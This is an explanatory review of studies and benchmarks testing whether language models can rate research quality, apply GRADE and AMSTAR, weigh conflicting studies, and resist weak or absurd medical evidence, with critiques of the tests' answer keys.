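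Combining people and software may help predict whether a study will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran markets on replication outcomes that were not yet published. People traded alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. The agents, which weren't language models, used 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics and publication venue, while the people could read the full text. The mixed markets matched or beat those with only software agents, except in marketing and education. Each of the six fields had only five studies, so one surprising replication could change a field's result.

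### What do overall quality scores measure?

Some researchers skip the individual checks and ask a model for a single quality score. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) covers 104,187 articles that British universities submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment. Senior researchers gave each article one to four stars for originality, significance and rigor. Only rigor is close to evidential quality, so a careful study that confirms a known result could score poorly because it lacks originality.

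The models saw titles and abstracts. The experts' scores for individual articles are secret, so Thelwall used the average score of each article's department. The models' scores correlated with this average at 0.285 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.252 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.239 for Gemma 3 27B. The correlation with the articles' own scores is probably higher, because averaging removes the differences between articles in the same department. In most fields, the larger models' scores track expert judgment slightly better than citation counts do.

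Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, tested models on H1 Connect, a site where invited biomedical experts recommend papers. After training on labeled examples, the best model was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing papers with at least three recommendations from unrecommended papers in the same journal issues. But accuracy stayed below 50% when the models had to predict whether experts had rated a recommended paper "Good", "Very Good" or "Exceptional", where guessing would score 33%. The models' outputs also correlated with citation measures, at up to 0.63 in the first task and 0.45 in the second. Experts recommend papers they find noteworthy, and researchers cite papers on popular topics, so neither comparison directly tests whether the models can recognize strong evidence.

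*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores with a university department's private ratings of 58 of its own articles. The correlations were positive and moderate whether the models read the full text or only the abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations, since a model can't assess methods it hasn't read. They consider a single score "usually meaningless" but think scores can help rank a set of papers.

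Arithmetic shows why a ranking can be useful when a verdict on one paper isn't. Suppose that models' scores and experts' ratings both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. If a reader picks two papers at random, the one with the higher model score is also the one that experts prefer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π:

| Correlation | Experts prefer the paper with the higher score | Papers in the model's top tenth that experts rate below average |
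|---|---|---|
| 0.285 | 59% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 2% |

At 0.285, the scores would help a funder find a better-than-average set of papers to read, but they would often mislead someone deciding whether to trust a particular paper. Averaging over hundreds of papers cancels much of the random error, but not shared biases such as the bias against older research and short abstracts that Langfeldt and colleagues mention.

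GPT-4o-mini gave the REF articles an average of 3.15 stars, and its scores for them correlated positively with expert judgment. But when Thelwall and colleagues had the same model score the 217 retracted or questioned papers, 73% of them averaged between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

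## Can models rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence?

A GRADE rating covers all the studies on an outcome, so a model can assess every trial correctly and still get the rating wrong. Suppose three trials test the same drug, and one large trial supplies 80% of the data. If only the large trial is at high risk of bias, a reviewer would probably lower the rating, because that trial largely determines the result. If only the two small trials are at high risk, she might not lower it. She also has to compare the trials' results, check whether the patients and outcomes fit the question, and decide how many levels to lower the rating for each problem.

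These judgments overlap. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, who recalculated thousands of Cochrane meta-analyses, describe six trials that compared metformin with the contraceptive pill in 199 women with polycystic ovary syndrome. The combined difference in body mass index was 0.45 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.74, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to moderate. The rater has to decide whether the interval is wide because there were few patients or because the trials disagree. The interval has the same width whether or not the calculation allows for disagreement, so the cause is the small number of patients, and it would be a mistake to take off another level for inconsistency.

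### How well do the older automated tools do?

The best-documented tools for rating a body of evidence are not chatbots. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) describes URSE, a program that applies a fixed algorithm, adapted from GRADE, to meta-analyses of randomized trials. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its ratings matched human evaluators' ratings 63.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Pairs of experienced reviewers applying GRADE agreed with each other no better in the study by Hartling and colleagues, where the higher of their two overall kappas was also 0.44.

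URSE did much better on most of the separate components:

| Component | What URSE uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecision | Number of participants | 97% |
| Inconsistency | I², a standard statistic | 90% |
| Risk of bias | Risk of bias in the trials | 73% |
| Quality of the review | AMSTAR, a checklist | 98% |

These accuracies are consistent with the lower overall agreement. If errors in the four components were independent and any single error changed the final rating, URSE would be right about 62% of the time (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.73 × 0.98). With perfect ratings for risk of bias, the figure would rise to 86%. The reported components don't include indirectness or publication bias, which depend most on knowledge from outside the meta-analysis.

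URSE also makes the task easier by replacing judgments with numbers. I² estimates how much of the variation between trials' results goes beyond chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of trials, and Q is the sum of each result's squared distance from the average, with more weight on precise trials. Suppose two very large trials find 30 and 34 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, each with a standard error of 1. Q is 8 and I² is 88%, which many reviewers would call high, although the two results have the same practical meaning. If the standard errors were 4, Q would be 0.5 and I² would be set to zero. A program that reads I² correctly can therefore still misjudge whether the trials disagree in a way that matters.

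EvidenceGRADEr (Šuster and colleagues, 2023) is a machine-learning system trained on the ratings in Cochrane reviews. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its F1 scores were 0.74 for overall quality, 0.78 for risk of bias and only 0.31 for inconsistency. The 0.74 comes from a simplified task that merged high with moderate and low with very low. With all four grades kept separate, the overall score was about 0.5.

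Some of the gap between the scores for bias and inconsistency may arise because F1 scores tend to be lower for rare problems. A tool that catches 70% of the cases in which reviewers lowered the rating and wrongly flags 15% of the others would have an F1 score of 0.78 if reviewers lowered the rating in 60% of cases, but 0.31 if they did so in 5%. EvidenceGRADEr may therefore be better at judging inconsistency than its score suggests, though a tool with so many false alarms would still be of little use for finding inconsistent evidence.

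URSE's 63.2% and EvidenceGRADEr's 0.74 are not directly comparable, because they are different measures from different sets of reviews. Neither is much evidence about current language models, which can read the trials and explain a rating.

### How do language models compare?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether models can rate the quality of the evidence on a question without seeing any studies. They drew questions from about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts. For each question, the model had to choose between the four GRADE levels and "missing". GPT-5 was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 32.1%, compared with 20% for guessing.

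This was partly a test of memory, and the answer key, which GPT-4o produced by reading the abstracts, was imperfect. "Missing" also depends on how a review's abstract is worded, which a model can't infer from the question alone.

The models also rarely recognized when randomized trials and observational studies disagreed. Wang and Chen asked whether each review had reported such a discrepancy. GPT-5 answered 59.1% of these questions correctly, but its F1 score for detecting a discrepancy was only 0.13.

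In a second test, GPT-4o-mini rated the evidence behind American Heart Association recommendations on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave an average of 4.1 to 4.2 to recommendations based on several randomized trials or meta-analyses, and 3.6 to 3.8 to those based on limited data or expert opinion. The order was right, but the scores for the strongest and weakest evidence differed by only about half a point. The model also gave about the same score, 3.9, to moderate evidence from randomized trials and moderate evidence from nonrandomized studies. GRADE normally starts randomized trials two levels higher than nonrandomized studies.

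More recent models can search for the evidence. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four downloadable models, including Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Super, on 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews. The reviews appeared between July and October 2026, so the models probably hadn't memorized them. Each model searched two databases of medical papers, read abstracts and wrote an answer with a GRADE rating.

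When the models could find the Cochrane review, their rating was within one level of the correct one in 96% to 98% of runs. This test is lenient, because a program that always answered "moderate" would have passed on 55 of the 65 questions. The models also retrieved the review in 83% to 87% of runs, so they could usually copy its rating instead of working one out.

Copying a review's rating is also risky because the rating may be out of date. In one run, Qwen3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review whose database record pointed to newer reviews. It didn't look for them and reported low certainty, although the current review found high-certainty evidence that the treatment made no difference.

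Even models that had read the right review often named its grade but didn't word the result to match. In 18% of their answers, the wording was stronger than the grade allows, typically because the answer named low certainty and then stated the effect without a "may". Some of these cases are debatable. Across the whole benchmark, 92 of the 202 answers with overly strong wording stated plainly that there was little or no difference, and Gumus leaves it to physicians to decide whether this counts as an error.

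To test whether the models could work out a rating themselves, Gumus hid all Cochrane reviews and limited the search to papers that existed when the reviewers ran their own search. In 43 of 160 runs, the model reached its message limit without answering. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the errors in 28 of the answers, chosen to include many of the worst. Eleven of these gave a lower certainty than the review, and nine overclaimed.

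The low ratings may have been reasonable. The models could read only abstracts, which often leave out details about blinding and missing data, and they couldn't see the full set of results that the reviewers had combined. The overclaims are harder to excuse. In one answer, Muse Glimmer called the evidence high-certainty and later described it as low to very low, while the review had found the effect very uncertain. The LLM judge accepted the later statement, and the answer passed.

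No physician has yet checked Gumus's scoring rules or results, and the test included no leading commercial model. Neither Gumus nor Wang and Chen gave a model the full reports of all the trials on an outcome and asked for a GRADE rating. In the MedEvidence benchmark, models receive the studies behind Cochrane reviews but have to give the conclusion instead of the grade. It is therefore still unknown how well the best models of late 2026 would rate a complete body of evidence.

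### Do models know more than they state?

A model might have information about the strength of evidence that it doesn't use when asked for a grade. Tayebi Arasteh seemed to find this in 22 downloadable models. Their stated grades were right 22.2% of the time, while a classifier trained on their internal activations was right about 47% of the time. The study used 20,611 graded claims and set aside 3,093 for testing.

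A program that always printed "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the typical classifier, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims were graded "low". The classifier seems far better than guessing only if we ignore this imbalance.

The accuracy of the stated grades is hard to interpret because a model that tends to answer "low" will score well whether or not it can assess the evidence. This may be why Meditron-7B, a small medical model, scored 38.8% while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.3%.

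Rank correlations are more informative here, because a program that always gives the same answer gets no credit. The classifier's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the correct grades. The models' stated grades had a correlation of −0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included eight examples.

Most of the information in the activations came from the wording of the claims. The study compared classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random claim with a particular grade than to a random claim without it. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

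| What the classifier used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words and letter patterns in the claim | 78.9% |
| The model's activations | 71.8% |
| The model's activations, tested on claims from a grading system left out of training | 52.0% |

Adding the activations to the word-based classifier made it worse. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, had the most informative activations, which would be odd if the activations reflected an understanding of medical evidence.

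The last row shows why wording was so useful. The claims came from four sources with different styles and different mixes of grades, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the source. When it had to grade claims from a new source, it did little better than chance. Within a single source, it still did somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of about 60%.

The models don't seem to use this signal either. When Tayebi Arasteh shifted six models' activations in the direction associated with stronger evidence, the models' expressed certainty changed no more than it did after a shift in a random direction.

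The answer key is a larger problem. Nearly all its grades came from sorting single trials into three bands by an automatic risk-of-bias score. The top band counted only as "moderate" and the middle band as "low". A model that called a well-run randomized trial strong evidence would always be marked wrong, and it had no information showing that "low" meant roughly average for this collection.

About three-quarters of the "high" claims describe medical practices that seemed well supported until a later trial overturned them. The answer key gives the grade from before the reversal, so a model that knew about the later trial and answered "low" would be marked wrong.

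Only 346 claims, fewer than 2%, have a grade based on an expert panel's judgment of a whole body of evidence. The study is therefore little help in judging how well even the tested models apply GRADE. It does show that people shouldn't trust these models to grade a bare claim. Tayebi Arasteh tested no closed models and notes that better prompts or some more training might narrow the gap between the activations and the stated grades.

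### Can models appraise a systematic review?

Checking how well a systematic review was done is easier than rating its evidence, because many of the questions are about facts in a single document. AMSTAR 2, the current version of AMSTAR, has 16 questions. Seven are critical, and a review that fails two or more of them gets the lowest of four overall ratings, "critically low".

In *Assessing the methodologic quality of systematic reviews using generative large language models*, Yao, Ergun and colleagues (2025) applied a GPT-4-based tool to 114 urology reviews. The tool matched human reviewers on 75% of individual questions and 89% of overall ratings. With step-by-step instructions, agreement rose to 93% on both the critical questions and the overall ratings.

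The overall figures are less impressive than they look. According to the human reviewers, only 10.5% of the reviews listed the studies they had excluded and explained why, and only 23.7% considered the risk of bias when interpreting their results. Both questions are critical, so at least 65% of the reviews must have failed both and been rated "critically low". The share is probably much higher once the other critical questions are counted, so a program that always printed "critically low" might come close to the tool's 89%.

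The individual questions show more clearly where the tool went wrong without the step-by-step instructions. The table gives the share of reviews that passed:

| Question | Human reviewers | GPT-4-based tool |
|---|---|---|
| Did two people select the studies independently? | 68% | 97% |
| Does the review describe its studies in enough detail? | 61% | 26% |
| Were the statistical methods for combining results appropriate? | 51% | 94% |
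| Does the review discuss differences between results? | 76% | 76% |

The tool approved the statistics of nearly every review, while the human reviewers approved only half. This question depends most on expertise and is one of the most important for GRADE, because inappropriate methods can make a combined result look too precise. Even where the tool and the reviewers approved the same percentage of reviews, they may have approved different ones. On the last question, they agreed in about three-quarters of cases.

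Simple yes-or-no questions give the best results. *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality* (Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 100 reviews with ReMarQ, a 27-item checklist of what a review reports. The best was a version of GPT-3.5, already an old model, that the team had trained on 300 reviews with human answers. It was 96.5% accurate, with a kappa of 0.90, and its kappa was above 0.60 on every item. When it assessed the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

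Such training may also teach a model one team's way of answering. Still, a kappa of 0.90 is far higher than any model has achieved on RoB 2 or GRADE, which suggests that well-defined questions make a large difference.

Without such training, older models did worse than people. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* reports that GPT-3.5 was 53% accurate on the original AMSTAR and Claude 3 Opus was 74% accurate, compared with 89% for individual human raters. Zhou and Hu also found more disagreement on AMSTAR 2 than on a simpler checklist for trials.

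Models can be too generous as well. Altammami and colleagues describe two studies in which models appraised clinical guidelines with a tool called AGREE II. In one, the models' scores averaged 12.5% higher than the human scores. In the other, they were 22 to 60 percentage points higher, depending on the part of the tool.

A good score on any of these checklists doesn't mean the evidence is strong. A careful review of five badly run trials should score well on AMSTAR 2 and still report very low certainty. A model that mistook the quality of the review for the quality of the evidence would make weak findings look well established.

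### Why does GRADE's own tool use fixed rules?

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool called GRADErater. Its first version runs on decision rules (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). The team wrote rules for each GRADE domain from official guidance, and GRADE experts validated them. The rules cover ordinary meta-analyses of two treatments and network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once. Features based on generative AI will come later.

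Rules make it easier to follow the team's principles, which include compliance with current guidance, transparency and human oversight. A rule always gives the same result for the same inputs, while language models often change their ratings of a trial when asked again. Users can also see which rule lowered the rating, and the developers can update a rule when the guidance changes.

The threshold counts that Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues proposed for separating imprecision from inconsistency could become such a rule. In the metformin trials, the interval crosses two thresholds whether or not the calculation allows for disagreement between trials, so the program would treat the problem as imprecision and leave the inconsistency rating unchanged.

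But a badly chosen rule gives wrong ratings even when it is applied the same way every time. Another way to detect inconsistency between studies is the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new study. In the 8,703 meta-analyses that Sousa‐Pinto and colleagues examined, 65% of these intervals crossed at least three thresholds. A rule that lowered the rating by one level for each threshold crossed would lower most ratings too far.

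Someone also has to judge the inputs to the rules, such as the risk of bias in each trial and the smallest effect that matters to patients. Guyatt, whose group is building a separate AI tool for GRADE, adds that reviewers must specify in advance which subgroups of patients they expect to benefit more. They also have to decide when an estimate is so close to zero that the question should become whether there is "little or no effect". A rule can't settle these choices without information about the purpose of the review.

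A language model could help supply some of these inputs, for example by finding the sentence that describes how a trial handled missing data. The rules could then turn the inputs into a rating. This would use each for what it does well, but a mistake in an input would carry over into the rating. Guyatt wants AI tools to justify all their key decisions so that a person can catch such mistakes.

The GRADErater team is still evaluating the tool's rules and interface, and will seek the working group's formal approval after revising them. Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* notice lists the prototype's launch alongside GRADEbot, a separate tool that helps people use GRADE.

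## Do models give weak studies less weight in their answers?

People usually ask a chatbot whether a treatment works, not how good a study is, so grading matters only if the quality of the evidence affects the answer. A model whose stated grades are no better than guessing, like those Tayebi Arasteh tested, might still rely on the stronger trials when it answers. Some researchers test this by giving models the studies behind an expert conclusion and checking whether the models reach the same conclusion. Others change one feature of a source and measure how much the answer changes.

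### Do models reach the reviewers' conclusions from the same studies?

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another, and comes with the studies the reviewers used, some in full and the rest as abstracts. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analyzed data but couldn't draw a conclusion) and insufficient data (there was too little to analyze).

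The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time (95% interval 56% to 68%), and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. Reasoning models were not consistently better than others, and extra training on medical text usually lowered the score. The team later added OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, which scored about 55%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

These scores look less bad next to human ones. The team gave 20 of the questions to three outside clinicians, who saw the same material as the models and took about ten minutes per question. Two scored 75% and the third scored 65%, and their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.43. With so few questions, the gap between the clinicians and DeepSeek V3 could be due to chance.

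Polzak and colleagues argue that models lack skepticism towards weak research. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. However, DeepSeek V3 also decided which studies agreed, by answering the question from one study at a time. For a question with a single study, this is almost the same as the test whose results it is meant to explain. When two clinicians also judged whether studies agreed, their judgments matched the model's 74% of the time.

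Studies can also disagree with a review without being weak. Two small trials may each find no significant benefit but show a clear one when reviewers combine them. A model that concludes there is no benefit has made a mistake in combining the results, but it may have judged the quality of each trial correctly.

Individual answers are better evidence that models overlook weaknesses. One question was about a trial in schools, where pupils and staff exposed to COVID-19 either took daily tests or isolated at home for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect on infections uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full paper but mentioned neither problem and answered "no difference". No other model answered correctly either.

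Another question was whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue in Parkinson's disease. The trial reported a significant improvement in the drug group and a smaller, non-significant one in the placebo group. These results don't show that the drug works better than placebo, because that requires comparing the two groups directly. The reviewers made that comparison and found no difference. Every model again got the question wrong, and DeepSeek V3 repeated the trial's reasoning, answering that fatigue was lower with the drug.

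Asking the models to consider quality did not solve the problem. Polzak and colleagues tried a second prompt that told models to summarize each study's design and population, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. Models still did worse on questions with low-certainty evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall performance fell by nearly 20%. The prompt may have been a poor fix, because its grading table ranked studies mostly by design. The table put ordinary randomized trials near the top, so it would have done little to reveal the missing data in the school trial. The summaries may also have left out details that the model needed.

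### What happens when studies conflict?

The November 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Ma and colleagues tests more directly whether models can choose between studies. It has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. In 1,440 questions the findings are compatible, in 901 they differ only because the studies examined different conditions, and in 481 the abstracts don't answer the question. The other 780 contain a real conflict, and the model has to choose the better-supported side.

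The four strongest models matched the reference answer at least 91% of the time in each of the first three groups. On the real conflicts, all eight models did badly, even with a label marking the studies as conflicting and instructions to choose a side. The table shows results for six of the models as shares of all 780 conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because some answers failed for other reasons.

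| Model | Same conclusion as the reference | Different conclusion, supported by a source | No main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34% | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19% | 23% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 13% | 16% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 11% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4% | 4% | 86% |

Most failures were refusals to commit to a conclusion, but these were much less common in the two best models. When Gemini chose a conclusion that a source supported, it agreed with the reference answer about 55% of the time, compared with about 45% for GPT-6.1 Terra. If most conflicts have two sides, a coin toss would do about as well. Either the models don't weigh the studies well or the reference answers are not much better than the alternatives.

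The reference answers may be unreliable. A program proposed them by scoring the abstracts for and against each candidate answer. It gave original research a slightly higher starting weight than reviews (0.65 against 0.62) and added up to 0.02 for a journal's impact ranking. The formula doesn't favor a randomized trial over an experiment on rats. Two reviewers then confirmed that each question was in the right category, that the answer addressed the question, and that the abstracts supported the answer. Zhang, Ma and colleagues write that the reviewers also kept only conflicts in which one side was clearly better supported. But people who check a proposed answer may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

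Some of the published examples are debatable. One question is how a heart hormone called ANP affects renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some rat studies report that ANP stimulates renin, and others report that it inhibits renin. The reference answer is "inhibits", so a model that called the evidence divided would fail. Another question is about a gene variant and colorectal cancer. The reference answer links the variant to a higher risk, but Gemini chose a lower risk because a meta-analysis among the supplied abstracts found one. The benchmark counts this as an error, although most rankings of evidence put a meta-analysis above single studies.

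The scoring rules also fail a model that declines to choose a side "even if scientifically defensible", and the prompt forbids "quality rankings", which a model could take as an instruction not to judge the studies. To test whether this ban mattered, the researchers reworded the prompt to explicitly let Qwen3.6-35B-A3B compare the strength of the evidence in 100 conflicts. The model matched the reference 9 times, up from 6 with the original wording, a difference that could easily be chance. The ban therefore doesn't explain that model's failures, but a stronger model might have benefited more from the change.

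The models may also be capable of more than they showed in this test, because the researchers turned off reasoning for GPT-6.1 Terra and the two Qwen models and kept it to a minimum for Gemini. The results also depend on the judge. On a sample of 144 answers to real conflicts, the main judge accepted 15% and a second judge accepted 24%.

### Are models too confident or too cautious?

Polzak and colleagues found that models were reluctant to answer "uncertain effect", while Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that models were reluctant to take a side. The test formats explain some of this difference. In MedEvidence, models pick one of five labels, and a cautious answer is sometimes correct. In the conflict benchmark, models write a short answer, so they can easily list both sides, but a cautious answer about a real conflict is always wrong.

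Another explanation is that models respond to visible disagreement between sources instead of weakness within them. DeepSeek V3 gave definite answers and overlooked flaws when it had a single study to work from, on school testing and on fatigue, but it hedged when studies disagreed. For example, MedEvidence asks whether surgical drains affect how often fluid collects after lymph nodes are removed. One trial's results pointed in both directions and the other found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect", but the reviewers had combined the trials and found no difference. The researchers chose these few examples to illustrate failures, but they suggest how the same model could be both overconfident and evasive.

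If this explanation is right, hedging would be a sign that the sources disagree, but a confident answer would give little indication of whether the research behind it is sound. The danger would be greatest when an answer relies on a single weak study, because no other source would contradict it.

Reviewers' conclusions can be wrong too. MedEvidence treats "no significant difference" as "no difference", although a trial that is too small can miss a real effect. One question asks whether, in stroke patients with a small hole between the upper chambers of the heart, closing the hole prevents further strokes better than drugs do. None of the three trials found a significant benefit in its main analysis, but one found a benefit among patients who followed their assigned treatment. The 2015 review concluded that there was no difference, while DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect". The benchmark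 marks the model's answer as wrong, but trials published in 2017 found that closing the hole does prevent strokes in some patients, so the model's answer was arguably better than the review's.

### What makes a source persuasive to a model?

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested what makes a model follow one source over another. They asked models disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and gave them one web passage for each side. They then edited the passages and measured how often a model's answer followed each one. Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question made a passage considerably more persuasive. Adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone had no effect or made it less persuasive.

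Wan and colleagues also asked the models how convincing each passage was. The ratings had little relation to which passages changed the models' answers, an early sign that models don't always use the grades they state. The models, which included GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 Chat, are now very old. It's also not clear that they were wrong to ignore added references, because references don't make the research in a passage any stronger.

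*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reported more encouraging results for models of a similar age. Stronger evidence often made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o more confident and more accurate. The effect depended on what made the evidence stronger. GPT-4o's accuracy improved when the evidence was more recent, came from a more credible source or included an experiment, but its confidence didn't always change to match.

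Models also respond to the kind of source. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 downloadable models conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. The conflicting facts were equally plausible, so only the source could favor one version. Most of the models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. These preferences are sensible when nothing else is known, but they don't reflect the quality of a study, since a popular newspaper can report a very weak one. Repeating a claim from a less trusted source could also reverse these preferences.

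Models tend to give more weight to how recent a source is than to how reliable it is. In Carletti, Phillips and colleagues' *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models had to predict whether a risk would be high or low from a written summary and a series of measurements that supported opposite predictions. When one source was more recent, the models usually followed it. They were less consistent when the prompt instead marked one source as unreliable, either by noting that its observations were incomplete or corrupted or by deleting half the measurements.

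The models made their largest errors when given a forecast from a tool. According to the prompt, the tool had analyzed the same observations the models could see, but its forecast was always wrong. Some models followed the forecast almost every time when it came after the observations. A research agent that reads another model's summary alongside the original paper might have a similar problem, though the study used artificial data and models that are small by current standards (at most 14 billion parameters).

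The order of the sources can matter too, and it has no bearing on quality at all. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six small downloadable models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each came with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it:

| What the model read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% |
| The correct page | 91.6% |
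| The incorrect page | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the same two pages changed 11% to 25% of each model's answers. The models did better when the correct page came first, but Carletti and colleagues found that later evidence usually had more influence, so readers can't correct for a single known bias. Order may matter less with research papers. When the MedEvidence team shuffled the studies, DeepSeek V3's score fell by five points and four other models' scores fell by one to three, but these changes could be due to chance.

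The models did worse with the incorrect page than with no source. Without a source, they were right more than four times in five, so they often gave up a correct answer because a single web page contradicted it. They also remained confident. The average gap between their confidence and their accuracy was 6 percentage points with the correct page and 46 with the incorrect one.

### Do the latest models do better?

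Some recent models respond strongly to reliability. In the scenarios by Zhang, Jiang and Lu, one source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. If the two now disagree about which of two equally likely answers is true, and their errors are independent, the chance that only the better source is right is 7/8 × 4/8, and the chance that only the other is right is 1/8 × 4/8. This gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the better source. If the sources are otherwise equal, a model should always choose the better source's answer, and swapping the track records should change its choice every time, an effect of 100 percentage points.

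GPT-6 Sol showed exactly this effect and Qwen3.8-27B showed none, but most of the 13 models fell between them. The table gives the size of the change in each model's choices, in percentage points, when the researchers changed one feature:

| Model | Source's track record | Time of the event reported | Order in the text | Quality of the current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
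| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 | 87 | 1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | 58 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 68 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 52 | 44 | 3 |

GPT-5.4 identified the more reliable source every time it was asked, but the track records changed its choices by only 6 points. The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers measured the effect of quality in scenarios where other features also varied. It seems to show that quality hardly matters even to GPT-6 Sol. The researchers also defined quality narrowly. In the low-quality version, a photograph or log no longer fully identified the item it was about, which is quite different from a flaw such as a lack of blinding in a trial.

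Models that ignore reliability may need to be told to use it. When Zhang, Jiang and Lu restated the relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of the track record rose from 1 to 26 points for Qwen3.5-27B. When they organized the facts by source and added a general rule for weighing evidence, the effect rose to 64 points. The same changes had almost no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, so a prompt that works for one model may fail for another.

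Pradhan and Goley, who planted impossible statistics in workplace messages, measured a source's pull on a model's estimate directly:

pull = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's figure − average of the other sources)

A pull of 0 means the model ignored the source, and a pull of 1 means it adopted the source's figure. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the customer retention rate, the analyst's pull was between 0.82 and 0.91, even though the model had called the analyst's confidence interval suspicious.

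Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned an impossible confidence interval in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and it still endorsed the source in 65% of those traces.

Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. They conclude that it produced blanket skepticism, because models that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted the valid ones less. Their own numbers are more encouraging for two of the models:

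| Model | Pull of impossible statistics, before and after the checklist | Pull of valid statistics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48, then 0.26 | 0.58, then 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67, then 0.28 | 0.68, then 0.50 |

The checklist made GPT-5.4 much more selective, with little loss of trust in sound statistics. But it made two of the other models trust impossible statistics slightly more, and a user would rarely know in advance which errors to list.

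### Do models accept false medical evidence?

An extreme test is to give a model studies whose conclusions no doctor would believe. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in 203 MedEvidence questions and the accompanying trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They left the rest of each trial report unchanged. A model could answer "uncertain" if it doubted the evidence.

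The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, mostly answered as if the trials were real. They expressed more doubt when given only the question, so they had some relevant knowledge but did not use it once they had the studies. A prompt that encouraged skepticism helped only a little. With that prompt, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, at most 13 percentage points higher for the altered questions than for the originals. Larger models expressed no more doubt than small ones.

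To accommodate the evidence for a SIM card as a treatment, one model wrote in its reasoning that the term might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. When the treatment was a toxic substance, up to 80% of responses showed no sign that anything was wrong. Mo and colleagues also examined the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it processed trials of a "toaster". After about six mentions, the activations for "toaster" resembled those for a real treatment.

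The prompts asked what the supplied studies showed, and a model that reports their results accurately has answered that question, which is not quite the same as recommending mustard gas. For nearly half the questions, the answer that matched the studies was that the treatment made no difference. Still, a doctor who read such a trial would at least say that it couldn't be right, and the models seldom did, even when they could answer in their own words.

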